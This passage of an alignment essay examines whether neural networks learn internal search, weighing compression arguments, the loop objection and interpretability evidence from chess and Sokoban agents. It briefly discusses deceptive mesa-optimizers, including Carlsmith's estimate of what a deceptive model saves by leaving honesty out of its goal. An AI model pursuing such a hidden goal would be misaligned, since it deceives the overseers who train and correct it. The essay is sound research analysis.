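Gradient descent works under different limits, because it adjusts the parameters of a computation whose size is fixed in advance. Vendrov gives illustrative figures of at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory, for a total of 5 billion operations. A network that compared 100 candidates could spend only 50 million operations on each, while one that went straight to an answer could spend all 5 billion on it. Training also doesn't reward the network for leaving operations unused. Search would therefore have to produce better answers to be favored, unless training rewarded it for being short. Vendrov thinks training rewards shortness far too weakly, if at all, to make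 up for dividing the operations among candidates.

A commenter gave another reason to expect a preference for short descriptions. Simple behaviours may occupy larger regions of parameter space, so a process that starts at a random point is more likely to end up in one. Vendrov replied with the counterexample of a model that consists of a single square matrix. In that model, some simple behaviours do occupy more of the parameter space than any single complicated behaviour. But a random matrix almost certainly has an inverse and no description shorter than itself, so the preference for short descriptions is negligible. The counterexample shows that the commenter's argument needs extra assumptions, but it doesn't show that the argument fails for language models, because real networks have far more structure than one matrix.

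Vendrov allows several exceptions:

- The argument covers only processes that compare candidates. Gradient descent might still favour control, as in a thermostat, which acts on the difference between the actual and the desired temperature without considering alternatives.
- In domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes, no shortcut is available. Search then costs little or nothing extra, and even a slight preference for simplicity could decide the matter.
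- Future training methods might force a model's description through a narrow channel, as DNA does for a brain. One possibility is training spread over many computers with slow connections between them.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, answered with two further reasons to expect inner search. First, some heuristics are general-purpose. A route planner can decide which paths through a maze to try first by ignoring the walls and using the straight-line distance to the exit. Ignoring a constraint gives useful guidance in many other problems too, so a search can be efficient without a separate set of hints for every task. Second, search is recursive. Planning a journey involves smaller searches for a way to the station, a suitable train and a place to stay, each with its own objective. A procedure that accepts any objective can do all of them, which makes it useful beyond the main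 problem.

Wentworth and Vendrov disagree partly because they define search differently. Wentworth means any general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution, and he considers listing candidates one by one the crudest form. Vendrov reserves the word for methods that evaluate many candidates. People solving hard problems may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities directly and otherwise rely on analogies and abstractions, so Wentworth would call their thinking search, while Vendrov would not call it very search-like. Wentworth's points weaken the claim that search takes a lot of computation, but they give no reason to think that training penalizes description length. Vendrov thinks it hardly does, which fits measurements showing that weight decay at ordinary settings leaves attention matrices near full rank.

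Even a strict limit on computation does not always favour stored answers. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger considers the smallest circuit that solves a set of tasks, each of which is to learn something from supplied data. For a few tasks, a lookup table would probably be smallest. But the table grows with every task added, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. If the algorithm takes 10 million logic gates and each stored answer takes 100, the table becomes larger than the algorithm after 100,000 tasks.

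A commenter objected that search has to beat heuristics as well as a plain table. The circuit could identify the kind of task and apply a very good heuristic for it, and people may use learning algorithms only because they don't know enough to write such heuristics down. Hubinger's counterexample was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, where it is hard to imagine heuristics that beat gradient descent. The commenter accepted that a table would lose on an unlimited set of inputs but still expected direct heuristics to win in most cases. Whether search wins therefore depends on how varied the tasks are and how much structure they share, and recited text doesn't help determine either.

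### Whether large models are simpler

Hubinger, writing as evhub, used double descent to argue that among models that fit their data perfectly, the larger ones are simpler. He suspected that larger models would have shorter descriptions if one could count only their "essential complexity". He did not mean that their weights take fewer bits to write down, since weights contain a lot of noise.

Hubinger explained this by treating training as a choice among candidate models. While the set of candidates is small, enlarging it brings in models that fit the data better. Once some candidates fit perfectly, enlarging the set only adds more perfect fits, and which one is chosen depends on training's implicit bias. If that bias favours simplicity, the chosen model gets simpler as the set grows. This is why he thinks mesa-optimizers remain a concern in large models.

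Memorization does not contradict this view. The models in Hubinger's comparison all fit their training data perfectly, so they all reproduce its answers and can differ only in what they do with other inputs. However, current language models are too small to fit all their training text, and Hubinger says that before the point of perfect fit, larger models can have more essential complexity than smaller ones. Rohin Shah responded that the case for mesa-optimization should not depend on double descent. Shah noted that people also have too few parameters to fit everything they experience, yet they should count as mesa-optimizers.

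Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025) defends a milder version of Hubinger's position in *Position: Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. Wilson argues that double descent and similar effects have ordinary explanations, and that the way to avoid overfitting is to combine a very flexible model with a soft preference for simpler solutions. Data can override a soft preference, so a model with one can still store a lot of text.

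None of this establishes that the simpler solutions involve search. John Maxwell pointed out that mesa-optimizers and the functions gradient descent finds may both be compressible, yet could be separate groups within the much larger class of compressible functions. Maxwell suspected that an agent comes from compressing many separate skills into one general method. A network whose skills could be compressed this way has not necessarily compressed them, and it might not apply the general method in a new situation.

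### Loops in a network without loops

Search is short in a programming language because a program can contain the instructions for one round and repeat them. *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]*, a blog post from early 2025, argues that this advantage disappears in most neural networks. In a feedforward network, information passes through each layer once, and each layer has its own weights, so a search that runs for 20 rounds needs 20 copies of the weights for one round. If one round takes 2 million weights, the network would need 40 million, while a program would need about 2 million numbers and a short instruction to repeat the round.

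The post's author adds that gradient descent would struggle to build these copies. It changes each weight in the direction that would help if the others stayed fixed, so it cannot coordinate many layers to build a loop that helps only once it is complete. A single gene, by contrast, can produce a structure that acts repeatedly throughout an animal's life. On this view, *Risks from Learned Optimization* overlooked that the most compact algorithm in code may not be compact in a network.

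Transformers are less restricted than this suggests. They apply the same weights at every position, so one copy of the weights for evaluating a candidate can evaluate many in parallel. Only steps that depend on earlier results need further copies in later layers, so a broad, shallow search needs far fewer weights than a deep one.

Gradient descent may not need much coordination either. The person who raised the loop objection at first believed that an existing experiment had refuted it, because simplified transformers trained on regression problems had learned to do something like gradient descent within a single pass. A commenter suggested that one step of gradient descent is close to what an attention layer does anyway, and that training will reinforce a step that lowers the loss whether or not other layers do the same. The person who raised the objection later decided that a result from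 such simple networks and special problems did not refute it in general. *Gradient descent in activation space* is also sceptical about real language models, describing the idea as attractive but reporting no known evidence that GPT models work this way.

Developers can build a loop into a transformer by running the same few layers several times. On reasoning tasks, such models have done about as well as ordinary ones with the same effective depth and several times as many parameters. But at equal computation, they memorize less and predict text less well than ordinary models. Reusing weights seems to reduce stored content more than reasoning ability, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two rise and fall together.

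Step-by-step reasoning in text also gives ordinary language models a loop. Each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so the same weights run again on the results of earlier runs. *Iteration Head* (2024) describes the written tokens as a tape on which a transformer can emulate a form of Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, which lets it solve a larger class of problems. In the example above, the model would need one copy of the machinery instead of 20. Vendrov's fixed budget also limits the model much less, because the model can write more tokens when a problem is hard.

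Under the loop objection, a model can still list options in words, rank them and pick the best, but this differs from running an optimization algorithm hidden in a single pass. The difference matters for safety, because developers can read the text, but it matters less for the compression argument. The weights have to specify how to propose and judge candidates whether the search runs through successive layers or successive sentences, and with written reasoning they have to specify it only once. The objection therefore applies mainly to what a model can work out before it writes its next token.

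### How much a compact design saves

Carlsmith's estimates of parameter savings are small, but they compare models that search for different goals, so they don't settle whether a model will use search or heuristics. A deceptive model that could leave a concept such as "honesty" out of its goal would save at most about a million parameters out of a trillion.

Carlsmith thinks the true saving is far smaller still, because a capable model will need the concept of honesty whatever its goal is. The only extra parameters are those for a pointer, something in the network that marks an existing concept as the thing to pursue. Suppose the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion. A distinct label for each takes 50 bits, so at one bit per parameter a pointer takes about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it would take about 14. Carlsmith doubts that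 real networks have such neat pointers and offers the figure only as an aid to intuition.

Replacing a large set of rules with search could free millions of times more parameters than Carlsmith's pointer uses. Suppose that a model handles some family of problems with 10 million rules of 50 parameters each, or 500 million parameters in total. A search procedure with 20 copies of its machinery takes 40 million, so it would free 460 million, about 9 million times as many as the pointer uses. A preference for simplicity that is too weak to affect the choice between two goals might still affect the choice between search and rules.

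The 460 million parameters are nearly 6 percent of an 8-billion-parameter model but only 0.05 percent of a trillion-parameter one. In the larger model, the scaling formula predicts that this much extra capacity would reduce loss by about 5 millionths of a nat per token. At that size, capacity pressure alone would do very little to make training replace stored text with search. The gain would be larger if search also gave better answers.

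### Planning in networks that play games

Game-playing networks provide direct evidence that training can produce something like search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs. Leela normally combines this network with a tree search, but the researchers examined the network alone. The network is a transformer that treats each square as a language model treats a token, so researchers can see which squares it stores information at.

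They gave the network puzzles with one clearly best line of play and replaced its internal activity on individual squares with activity from a slightly different position. The network's choice of first move depended unusually strongly on squares involved in later moves, including the square where the player's next move would land. Some attention heads carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A probe, a small model trained on the network's internal activity, predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy.

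Search requires comparing candidates, so looking ahead along one line does not qualify, and the researchers did not test for such a comparison. A follow-up by Cruz (2025), *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network considers several lines and that it processes information about moves up to seven ahead. How far ahead it looks varies greatly by position.

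Evidence from Sokoban comes closer to showing search in the full sense. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined an agent that learned to play from rewards alone, with no planning algorithm built in. They used probes to read from its internal state where it planned to move and push boxes, and when they edited these plans, its behaviour changed to match. The plans appeared at about the same stage of training as the agent's ability to play better with extra time to compute. The planning process resembled a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

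Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a similar agent in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. On difficult levels, the agent sometimes walked in circles, which gave it extra steps of computation before it committed to a push. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), by some of the same researchers, traces how the network builds its plans. Parts of the network extend a path square by square. When the path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so an alternative can take over. The agent therefore generates partial plans, tests them against the level and drops the ones that fail.

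These networks had favourable conditions for search. The Sokoban agents are recurrent (they apply the same weights at every step), so they avoid the loop objection. Their randomly generated levels also resemble the mazes in Vendrov's exceptions. Leela's network has no such loop, but it learned chess by imitating moves that a tree search rated highly, and language models are not trained so directly on the results of search.

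It is less clear whether search arose in them because it was compact. The agent in the 2024 Sokoban study has 1.29 million parameters, which could store about 4.6 million bits at the highest capacity estimate. The standard training set has 900,000 levels. If each solution took 40 moves with four options per move, a complete table of solutions would take 72 million bits, about 15 times what the network can hold. So the agent could not have memorized the training levels, perhaps partly for lack of room. But this limit did not force the network to search, because a modest set of heuristics would have fit easily.

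Performance explains the planning more directly. A stored solution is useless on a new level, and general heuristics fail when a level depends on the exact arrangement of its walls and boxes. An agent that plans can solve such levels, and it solves more of them when it has longer to think. Planning therefore earns more reward, so training reinforces it whether or not training also favors short descriptions. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train Sokoban agents of many sizes, including some large enough to store every training solution. Planning should weaken or disappear in the largest agents if it came mainly from a lack of room, but it should remain if it came from better play on unfamiliar levels, provided that training kept supplying such levels.

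Weak compression pressure would therefore remove only one of the reasons to expect search. In the toy model in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, varied environments favour search even without any preference for short programs. Language models rewarded for solving unfamiliar problems are in a similar position to the Sokoban agents, and they can search in the text they generate without a loop in their layers. Such a model could recite whole books and still choose its actions by search.
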